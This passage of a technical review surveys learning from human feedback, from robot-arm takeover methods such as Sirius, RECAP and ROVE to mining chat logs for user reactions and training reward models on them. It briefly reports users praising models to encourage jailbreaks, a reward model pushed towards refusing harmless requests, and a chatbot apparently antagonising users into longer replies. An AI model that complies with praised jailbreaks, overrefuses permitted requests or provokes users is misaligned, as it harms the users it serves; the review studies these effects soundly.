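where $P(c)$ is the class's share of the recordings and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have in training. Takeovers always get half of the training. The robot's last 15 actions before a takeover get nothing, because the operator needed about two seconds to react, and 15 actions take about that long. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions fill the rest. With invented shares for the recordings, the weights come out like this:

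| Data | Share of recordings | Share of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot's actions just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

The journal version of *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2024) explains that Sirius keeps the robot's own actions because they stabilise training. Without them, the method would reduce to human-gated DAgger. Sirius differs from IWR mainly in discarding data from the seconds before a takeover and in preventing routine robot data from crowding out the demonstrations.

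Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones: fitting two gears onto shafts and packing a coffee pod into a drawer. Each of the three rounds lasted until the operator's takeovers had produced a third as much data as the original demonstrations, so the takeovers roughly doubled the amount of human data. Without operator help, the final policies had success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real arm than the best earlier methods. The real-arm results come from 32 test runs per method and a single training run.

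The operator's share of the work fell each round in all four tasks, and fell further than with IWR. By the third round of gear fitting, the arm needed only a few brief takeovers in ten consecutive attempts. But each task had only one operator, who still had to watch the arm the whole time.

Difficult attempts were the most useful data. When Liu and colleagues limited storage to 500 attempts, out of more than 3,000 for one simulated task and 1,600 for the other, the best rule was to discard the attempts with the fewest takeovers. The resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on everything and learned twice as fast.

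Because the operator rescued every failing attempt, all the recorded attempts ended in success, and a value function trained on them had no failures to learn from. Liu and colleagues tried a standard reinforcement learning method on the same data, with a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for each step under human control and −0.25 for each step just before a takeover. The method failed to learn useful values. The bonus for human control may have made this worse, as a similar bonus did when Teegavarapu and colleagues used a single value function.

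### Adding trial and error

HiL-SERL, which Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine introduced in 2024, also lets the robot learn from its own failures. The robot arm practises a task by reinforcement learning, and a person can take over at any time. The algorithm stores the takeovers with the robot's own attempts and learns the value of both from their outcomes, so the robot doesn't have to copy the person. A takeover mainly gives it experience of situations on the way to success that it might not have reached by chance.

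This makes few assumptions about the person, but the robot can need a lot of practice. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise simulated arms on two tasks, HiL-SERL failed to learn either task within the allotted steps and needed considerably more interventions than their own method, Q-OIL. On a real arm, with one supervisor and three tasks (putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg), Q-OIL had success rates 10–50% higher than the alternatives with almost 30% less human effort.

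### RECAP

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies the same combination to a much larger model. This is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. The training method is called RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies").

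The RECAP paper argues that corrections alone are unlikely to be enough. An operator who takes over disrupts the robot's work, and even experts don't make corrections consistently. Corrections can fix large mistakes, but they do little for finer qualities such as speed. As the shirt-folding robot approached the speed of the people who had demonstrated the task, it became hard for anyone to correct it at all. RECAP therefore uses corrections to fix large mistakes and the robot's own attempts to refine the details.

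**Collecting data.** The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert operator monitors some of the attempts and takes over when necessary. The whole attempt goes into the data, including the robot's mistakes.

**Learning to predict progress.** The reward for each step is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt,}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt,}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

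where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. During an attempt that will succeed, the total future reward is therefore minus the number of steps left. A second, smaller network learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. Its prediction rises as the robot makes progress and drops when it makes a mistake.

**Judging actions.** RECAP estimates an action's advantage by comparing the next 50 steps with what the value function $V$ had predicted:

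$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+49}r_{t'}+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$. Suppose that $V$ predicts 1,000 more steps for a cup of espresso. If it predicts 930 after the next 50 steps, the robot has saved 20 steps, and the advantage is $-50-930+1000=20$. If the robot drops the coffee holder and the prediction rises to 1,200 steps, the advantage is −250.

**Training the policy.** RECAP adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input when an action's advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given these labels. In deployment it always receives the positive label, so it favours actions like those that went better than expected.

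An invented choice between two ways of gripping a shirt shows the effect. Suppose that the robot used grip A in 70% of the recordings and grip B in 30%, and that 20% of the A grips and 80% of the B grips earned a positive label. With the positive label as input, a model that has learned these proportions uses grip B with probability

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx0.63.$$

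The robot uses the better grip about twice as often as before, although it was trained only to predict recorded actions. Training this way suits large robot models because the usual reinforcement learning methods need the exact probability of an action, which many of these models can't calculate. It also lets the model learn from bad attempts.

The threshold controls how selective the label is. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot already succeeded most of the time but was slow, they set it so that only about 10% did.

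Corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. Physical Intelligence used expert operators, but this is still a strong assumption, since the corrections in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study were poor.

The model first goes through the value and policy training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. For each new task, it learns from demonstrations of that task before collecting its own experience. After each round of collection, training restarts from the general model instead of the latest specialised one, which Amin and colleagues found helps prevent drift.

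### What RECAP achieved

The main measure is throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability. The table compares the final models with models that had learned the task only from demonstrations, except in the last row, which gives the final success rate.

| Task and time limit | Attempts collected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | 300 without corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% after the first round |
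| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso, 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Assembling cardboard boxes, 600 s | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, after falling in the first round |
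| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up, 200 s | About 1,000 autonomous, 658 with corrections | 97% success |

Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The espresso robot ran for 13 hours straight, and another robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The boxes were for real packaging in a factory.

These are the company's own results, from its own robots, with people judging success. A 13-hour run is impressive, but it gives no failure rate. The human effort was also considerable. An operator would have spent about 24 hours supervising the 429 espresso attempts with corrections if each lasted 200 seconds, and 120 hours supervising the 720 box attempts with corrections if each lasted 600 seconds. People also had to label the outcomes and reset the robots.

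None of the experiments trained the same task with and without corrections, so the effect of the corrections remains unknown. The tasks with the largest gains used both corrections and outcome labels. The T-shirt and shorts task used no corrections, so its results show that outcome labels can improve a robot that already works fairly well. The collar task is less clear evidence for this. Amin and colleagues write that the robot learned it "without any intervention data", but their appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same experiment, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

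A separate test of the training method compared RECAP with two established reinforcement learning methods, using the same data for T-shirts and shorts. Both methods had far lower throughput than RECAP and barely improved on learning from demonstrations.

### Deciding how much a correction should count

In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) consider robots that may have improved so much that an earlier correction no longer helps. In one task, the robot must press a bell from above. A robot that learns only from the reward for ringing the bell tends to approach from the side, which risks knocking it over, so the operator intervenes to restore a safe position.

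OHP-RL records the person's action $a_p$ and the action $a_w$ that the robot had proposed. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success, it trains the policy to reduce

$$\beta(s)\big(\|\tilde a-a_p\|-\|\tilde a-a_w\|\big),$$

where $\tilde a$ is what the robot would do now. This pulls the robot towards the person's action and pushes it away from the rejected one. The gate $\beta(s)$, a number between 0 and 1 that a separate network learns, sets how strongly it does so in situation $s$. Where the person intervened, the gate's target is

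$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s)=\sigma\big(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,\tilde a)\big).$$

As in predictive preference learning, $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The target falls as the robot improves relative to the correction. In situations where the robot acted without human intervention, training pulls the gate towards 0.

The target never drops very far, though. It is 0.5 when the person's action and the robot's are equally good. With a single reward of 1 for success, and ignoring the algorithm's bonus for varied actions, values lie between 0 and 1, so the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73. Training would therefore still pull a robot somewhat towards the old corrections, even after it had clearly surpassed its supervisor.

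Mo and colleagues tested the method on a real arm. After training, the robot worked alone, with these success rates:

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, modified for this comparison | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HiL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

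SILRI, the closest competitor, trains a separate policy to imitate the corrections and keeps the robot's policy close to it. Mo and colleagues don't report the number of test runs, so the difference between 68% and 66% on the sandbag may be due to chance. They report how intervention rates fell during training, but not how many hours people spent supervising.

In a more telling test, the operator gave cruder corrections, only moving the arm away from danger instead of to a good position for continuing the task. The success rate of SILRI, which imitates corrections, fell from 66% to 30% on the sandbag task, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%.

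Mo and colleagues also separate the effect of corrections from that of the task reward, which RECAP's experiments don't do, at least for the bell task. When they removed the part of the policy's training that pursues the reward and kept the corrections, success fell from 100% to 34%. When they kept the reward but fixed the gate at 0.5, success was 76%. With a gate that learned to approach 0.5 where people had intervened and 0 elsewhere, success returned to 100%, but the robot took 3.0 seconds per press instead of 2.4. For this task, most of the gate's benefit seems to come from limiting where corrections apply, while comparing the person's action with the robot's mainly makes the robot faster.

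### When taking over is itself difficult

Humanoid robots are much harder to take over than a single arm. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a humanoid whose operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls it with their own body and hands. When a supervisor sees a failure coming, the robot pauses, and the operator copies its posture as closely as possible before taking control. Even skilled operators tend to hesitate at first or pull the hand back while they adjust. Training on these takeovers as if they were good demonstrations teaches the robot to hesitate too.

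ROVE divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, which lasts until the person starts making real progress, and a recovery stage. Like RECAP, it gives a reward of −1 for each step and a large penalty for failure, but it also applies the failure penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. The operator's initial fumbling therefore counts as part of the failure, and the value function learns what a good recovery looks like only from the recovery stage.

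The recoveries also vary in quality, and an average would undervalue situations from which a good recovery is possible. ROVE therefore trains its value function with the loss

$$\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}[\hat V<V]\big|\,(\hat V-V)^2,$$

where $V$ is the current estimate and $\hat V$ is the value that the recorded outcome suggests. At $\tau=0.5$ this gives the ordinary average. A higher $\tau$ penalises estimates that are too low more heavily than estimates that are too high. If half of the recoveries from some position are worth −100 and the other half −500, the average is −300, but with $\tau=0.9$ the estimate settles at −140. Because this value function rates situations and not actions, it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The policy then learns from positive and negative labels, much as in RECAP.

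The team tested ROVE on two tasks over three rounds of robot attempts and human takeovers. Success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping marks off a whiteboard (20 test runs per policy) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster (30 test runs per policy). Human-gated DAgger, which copies the takeovers, was trained on the same kind of attempts and did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations. ROVE had a higher average success rate than the team's own version of RECAP, which treated everything after the adaptation stage as good.

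The end point of the adaptation stage may also matter. In one whiteboard comparison, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered the success rate from 65% to 50%, but with 20 runs that is a difference of only three successes.

ROVE's operator has time to prepare because the robot can stand still, and the team cuts the pause out of the recording. Grabbing a steering wheel takes far less adjustment than matching a humanoid's posture, but a car in traffic can't pause, so any hesitation by the driver happens while the car is moving and becomes part of the demonstration.

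## Finding feedback in ordinary conversations

When a person takes over a robot, the computer records the exact moment. A chat log has no such marker. It contains only messages, and a developer who wants to learn from them must first work out which ones react to the assistant's last answer, and whether the reaction is good or bad. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Software discards conversations in which the user wrote only once, because they contain no reaction.
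2. It pairs each later message from the user with the answer before it.
3. A labeller, usually another language model, assigns the message to a category.
4. People label a sample by hand, and the developer checks the labeller against them.

This produces a list of answers marked as good, bad or unjudged, sometimes with the user's words attached, before any training starts.

Suppose that a user asks how long to boil eggs and the assistant answers "ten minutes". The user's next message could be any of these:

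| Next message | Category | Verdict on "ten minutes" |
|---|---|---|
| "No, I wanted them soft-boiled." | Complaint with a correction | Bad, and shows how to fix it |
| "That's wrong." | Complaint without a correction | Bad |
| "From cold water or boiling?" | Request for clarification | Incomplete |
| "How long do I boil eggs for runny yolks?" | Rephrased request | Bad, or the question was too vague |
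| "Great, thanks!" | Praise | Good |
| "What's a good recipe for pancakes?" | Next task | None |

A user who moves from asking about eggs to asking about pancakes may have been satisfied or may have given up on the eggs. A labelling prompt in *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, requires observable language in the next message as evidence of a reaction, and otherwise records that the user continued without an observable change. *TRACE* (2026), a method for improving AI agents, instead counts an abrupt change of topic as a possible sign that the user gave up. It multiplies the labeller's confidence in each signal by a weight (1.0 for explicit signals, 0.8 or 0.5 for implicit ones) and investigates the session if the highest result reaches 0.7. Signals with a weight of 0.5 can therefore never trigger an investigation, however many occur.

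### How much feedback a log contains

The categories in the table come from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), an earlier paper by the group behind the vegan pasta example. The researchers took 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models, and removed those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback. They included 101 instances: 37 rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 18 complaints with a correction, 13 complaints without one, and 9 cases of praise. A second person relabelled part of the sample, and the two labellers' agreement on what counted as feedback was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

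Don-Yehiya and colleagues then gave the task to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Their prompt defined the five categories and told the model to copy out the words that contained the feedback, so that a script could check that the user had written them. Mixtral marked 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human labels, a precision of 43%. It missed 43 of the 101 instances that humans had labeled. It put only 38 of the 58 it found in the right category, though it never confused praise with criticism.

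The categories were essential. When the prompt asked only for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, Mixtral marked 693 passages and none matched. It often marked the user's original request, which can't be feedback because it comes before any response. Asking for a confidence score didn't help, because the model gave the top score to over 96% of cases.

Across the whole collection, the method extracted 173,859 examples from the 334,319 conversations that were long enough. If its error rates were the same across the collection, only about 75,000 of those examples would be real, and the method would have missed about 55,000 others. These estimates are probably too harsh, since many of the errors were debatable. In one, the assistant had explained how it worked and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified this as a request for clarification, while the human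 labeller classified it as a new question.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, made the test harder by labelling every user message after the first in about 110 conversations. Some came from LMSYS, whose users were comparing models, and the rest from WildChat, a collection of more everyday requests. GPT-4o-mini, given a prompt with worked examples, found 69% of the feedback in short excerpts but only 36% in whole conversations. In whole conversations, the model was right 42% of the time about whether a message contained feedback. About two-thirds of the messages did, so labelling every message as feedback would have been more accurate. The paper also reports 55% accuracy on the finer choice between good, bad and no feedback. Merging "good" and "bad" can't make a correct label wrong, so the two figures can't describe the same set of labels, and neither is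 a firm estimate.

Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on the definition. Liu and colleagues found it in more than half of users' later messages. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 did, but those conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used a narrower definition and had a language model rate the emotion in messages that 372 Google developers sent to a coding assistant. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. A developer who calmly asks for a label on the y-axis is giving negative feedback by Liu and colleagues' definition, but the message counts as neutral in the Google study.

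Even 8% is over thirteen times the 0.6% of turns that the same developers rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The emotion labels matched human readers' judgements in 75% of 150 sampled turns. Pasted error messages were a common source of mistakes, because a crash report looks negative whatever the developer thinks of the assistant. Nam and colleagues therefore used a second prompt to separate the developer's own words from the pasted text, and rated only the developer's words.

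### Which answers users praise or criticise

In the examples that Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted, criticism was about 15 times as common as praise, probably because a correction helps the user get a better answer and thanks don't. Liu and colleagues found that feedback becomes more frequent as conversations go on, especially in LMSYS. They also checked whether users were mostly complaining about refusals, but fewer than 3% of answers were refusals, and the rate was about the same for praised, criticised and randomly chosen answers.

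In both collections, requests whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read the conversations and found users thanking the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. Some LMSYS users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it past its safety training, and used praise to encourage it. A system trained to repeat whatever users praised would also learn from these conversations.

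The quality of the request also matters. Liu and colleagues automatically scored requests on seven criteria, such as specificity. In LMSYS, random requests averaged 0.31, those that led to criticism 0.23 and those that led to praise 0.18, so some of the criticism may result from vague questions. WildChat showed no such pattern. Its praised requests scored slightly above average (0.33 against 0.31) because they were much more creative, although they were less specific than random requests.

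### Whether the content of a complaint helps

A complaint often explains what the user wanted, so Liu and colleagues tested whether using that information produces better training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to replace ones that users had criticised, first given only the original request, then given the old answer and the complaint as well. They trained two small models on each set and tested them on MT-Bench and WildBench. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers. WildBench consists of real users' requests, which are about five times as long and usually more precise.

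| Source of chats | Model trained | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons but hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below the 26.0 it had scored before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the request already spells out what the user wants. The vegan pasta correction could mislead a model in the same way.

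Knowing which answers users had criticised, without the text of their complaints, didn't help much either. Training on new answers to the requests behind the criticised answers worked better than training on new answers to random requests in two of the four MT-Bench comparisons and none of the WildBench ones.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had reported better results from praise. After training on 8,448 praised answers, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its original version in 78% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. But the original had not been trained as a chatbot, and training it on the same number of random chats gave a 75% win rate. Most of the gain therefore came from training on any chats, rather than from selecting answers that users had praised.

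### How the choice of signal changes a chatbot

A developer can avoid categories and measure something simpler about the user's next message, such as its length. Pang and colleagues compared several such signals using 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. For each signal, they marked replies as good or bad according to what the user did next. They then trained a classifier to predict the mark from the conversation up to and including the reply. The chatbot writes 20 possible replies and sends the one the classifier scores highest.

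Crowdworkers compared the new replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the new replies won minus the percentage they lost. The other columns give the share of replies with each property.

| What counted as a good reaction | Lead | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot, no signal | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
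| Any reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 words or more | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 words or more, positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The crowdworkers liked the 20-word signal best, but it increased unfriendly replies from 18 to 25. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot antagonised people into answering at length, since a long message counts even if it is angry. The increase could also be chance, as each figure is out of only 200 replies. The joy signal had a clearer effect on controversial replies, which fell from 34 to 17.

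One drawback of rewarding joy is that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as an injustice that the user is angry about or a bad day they want to discuss. Every signal made the chatbot ask for information more often. With two of the three signals that included a mood, it also asked more off-topic questions, perhaps because such questions keep people talking.

The classifiers were right only 60% to 76% of the time on a test with equal numbers of good and bad replies. Even so, using them to pick the best of 20 candidates halved the share of controversial replies in some cases and greatly increased it in others, because choosing among that many candidates amplifies whatever the classifier has learned.

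### Mouse movements and gaze

People who never reply to a chatbot may still leave traces of how they read its answers. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded such traces from 59 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers chose topics and asked questions about them. In about half of the tasks, they saw answers from two language models side by side and said which they preferred. Ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the webcam to estimate which character of text the worker was looking at.

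Chang and colleagues then tried to predict the preferred answer in 695 comparisons:

| Information available to the predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 55% |
| Text and gaze | 61% |
| Text and mouse | 63% |
| Text, mouse and gaze | 64% |

Guessing would be about 50% accurate. The most useful clues were how long the worker spent on each answer and how far into it they got, since people tended to finish the answers they liked. Mouse movements were more informative for long answers, partly because the worker had to move the mouse over the answer to scroll. For short answers, the predictor relied more on gaze.

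The 64% accuracy is probably an overestimate. The researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. Without this selection, the accuracy was 61%. The workers also had to rate the answers before they could ask another question, which may have made them read more carefully than someone who only wants an answer.

Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Another language model judged the answers on a 10-point scale. Training on preferences predicted from text improved the answers by 0.12 points, and adding the mouse data raised the improvement to 0.35. Adding gaze as well reduced it to 0.19, even though gaze had made the predictions slightly more accurate. The researchers suspect that the predictor had fitted noise in the webcam data.

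The method also needs new recordings for each round of training, because the developer has to track people's mouse movements as they read the changed model's answers. Pang and colleagues' classifier needs only the text, so it can score a reply that nobody has read.

### Consent and privacy

A company that adopted this method would have to keep tracking its users as long as it kept training. Chang and colleagues obtained the workers' consent, stored no video of them and anonymised their identities before releasing the data. They warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or even eye movements without consent. Mouse tracking is easier to hide, because estimating gaze requires a webcam and a calibration step that users would notice.

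Chat logs are collected with different kinds of permission. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. GitHub uses Copilot data unless the user opts out. Google's server recorded developers' messages automatically, which Nam and colleagues count as an advantage because it avoids many of the biases of laboratory studies. Asking for permission conflicts with this advantage, because people who know that someone is analysing their messages may write differently.

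Chats that users have agreed to share can still contain private information, which a model trained on them might later reveal. Liu and colleagues raise this concern and ask that others use their method only for research. Pang and colleagues used data with identifying details removed. These precautions don't address whether someone who agreed to share a conversation also agreed to let software infer their mood from it.

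### Who labels the messages and who replies

Most of these studies check their labels against the judgments of other people who read the conversation, but those readers can't be sure what the user felt. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) instead used a collection of 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that disappointed them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after a disappointing answer. Saito and colleagues tested whether software could pick out those messages. They measured roughly the average precision as the software goes from marking only the surest cases to marking everything, so random marking would score 17.8%.

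The best methods scored about 33%. GPT-5.1 scored 26% when it saw only the user's message, and 20%, barely better than chance, when it also saw the answer before it. With the extra context, it seems to have mistaken ordinary changes of topic for complaints. In one case, the assistant had explained how to write a search function and the user's next message was just a line of code, which GPT-5.1 wrongly labelled as dissatisfaction. *TRACE*'s rule about abrupt changes of topic could cause the same error.

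A small model that saw only the assistant's answer, not the user's reaction, scored 32%. This suggests that the reaction added little information beyond the answer itself, though scores varied a lot between test splits. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some methods. For example, "SHORTER" is hard to interpret alone, but easier after a request for an Instagram bio.

Language models are better at some kinds of labelling than others. In Pang and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time on simple questions, such as whether a reply was controversial. It agreed only 64.5% of the time on which of two replies was better, compared with 86% for the crowdworkers' majority vote. How people check the labels also matters. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a language model sorted users' next messages into four outcomes, and one person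 checked a sample of the positive cases, which can reveal false alarms but not reactions the model missed.

Better labels would still describe only the users who wrote back. About two-thirds of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and a third of those at Google, were too short to contain a reaction. The reactions that do exist can misrepresent users as a whole. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 700 are satisfied with the answer and 300 are not. If 20% of the satisfied users and 60% of the dissatisfied ones write back about it, the log will contain 140 satisfied reactions and 180 dissatisfied ones. That makes 56% of the reactions negative, although only 30% of the users are dissatisfied.

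Now suppose the assistant improves. It satisfies 800 users, and because its answers are more complete, only 10% of them write back. The dissatisfied users behave as before. The log now contains 80 satisfied reactions and 120 dissatisfied ones, so the negative share has risen to 60%. A developer who watched only that figure would conclude the assistant had got worse.

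## Training a language model on users' replies and edits

Knowing that a user disliked an answer isn't enough to train on. Training changes the probability of particular words, and a reply like "That's wrong" doesn't contain the words the assistant should have written. A developer has to get better words from another source or find a way to train without them.

### Building pairs of answers

A language model can itself write the preferred answer to pair with a rejected one. *WildFeedback* (2024) is an early dataset of such pairs. According to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the dataset covers about 20,000 conversations, roughly 3% of WildChat, in which users showed dissatisfaction or asked for corrections or revisions.

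Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, also start from WildChat. By GPT-4o's count, 26.5% of its user messages asked for another attempt and gave feedback. Their first method uses those messages:

1. A language model summarises each user's past conversations in a short description of their preferences, called a persona.
2. The model rewrites the answer that the user criticised, with the criticism in view.
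3. A reward model, which is a network trained to score answers, scores both versions. Software discards rewrites that score lower than the original, along with other low-quality pairs.
4. Training makes the rewrite more probable relative to the original.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without needing a reward for each answer. It maximises

$$\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\Big]\Big),$$

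where $y^+$ is the rewrite, $y^-$ is the original answer, $x$ is the conversation, $p$ is the persona and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The square bracket starts at 0. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, it rises to $\log 4\approx1.39$.

Many requests get no useful reply from the user, so a second method works without one. The model writes 64 answers to the request, and a reward model scores them, with the persona as an additional input. The best and worst answers form a training pair. The user's behaviour affects this training only through the persona.

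Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The table's middle column shows how often a language model, judging as the user might, preferred the new answer to ChatGPT's original. AlpacaEval is a standard test in which a language model compares answers to general requests.

| Training | Judged as the user might | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
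| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Best and worst of 64, no persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Best and worst of 64, with persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement didn't need the users' feedback. Rewriting the same answers without it gave 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained in the middle column and nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval. The feedback and the personas mattered more for satisfying the individual user. Ten human judges preferred both versions to the untrained model in nearly three-quarters of comparisons, but that study didn't compare them with training that ignored the feedback.

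Guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. Filtering may have mattered this much partly because Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on another company's outputs. As a result, the complaints in the training data follow answers that the users never saw.

They also tested the method on mathematics, using 10,000 wrong solutions and simulated users who pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But human annotators had already located the mistakes, which real users asking for help often can't do.

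### Training a reward model on reactions

A pair compares only two particular answers, but a reward model can score any answer, including ones that the assistant starts to write only after several rounds of training. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model directly on users' reactions. They had an open language model sort follow-up messages in WildChat into five levels of satisfaction, then dropped the ambiguous middle level. This left 186,000 examples labeled 1 (rejection), 2 (correction of an error), 3 (positive engagement) or 4 (explicit satisfaction).

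The labels have an order but no natural spacing, since the step from 1 to 2 needn't equal the step from 3 to 4. The reward model therefore estimates three probabilities: that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}[y>k]\log P(y>k\mid x)+\mathbb{1}[y\le k]\log\big(1-P(y>k\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the conversation including the answer. The final score is the expected label,

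$$R(x)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(y>k\mid x).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6.

The third label is the most doubtful. Only about 1% of follow-ups contained explicit praise, so the researchers also counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. In the boiled-egg example from the previous section, "From cold water or boiling?" could count as mildly positive, but under Don-Yehiya and colleagues' categories it would be a sign that the answer was incomplete.

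Correcting a few labels can greatly change how a reward model scores refusals. Users often complain when an assistant correctly refuses a request, so Peng, Qi and colleagues had a language model find these complaints and correct their labels. There were only 572 such complaints, or 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5% without them. However, it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal for only 72.0% of harmless requests, down from 97.0%. An assistant trained on its scores could well refuse too often.

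On standard tests, the larger reward model did about as well as eight conventional ones trained on preference pairs. It scored highest on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether length and style bias a model's judgments, with 69.7% against 62.8% for the runner-up. But it scored 86.0% on RewardBench, against 95.1% for the leader, and predicted human preferences slightly less well than several of the others.

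The researchers then used it to score answers while training Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 prompts. For each prompt, the current version of the model wrote eight answers, and DPO trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model scored the answers. When the model instead trained on answers it had written before training began, the average reached only 58.6. Peng, Qi and colleagues suggest that, as the model changes, these older answers stop resembling what it writes. That run also used four answers per prompt instead of eight, which may explain part of the gap.

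### Self-distillation from the user's next message

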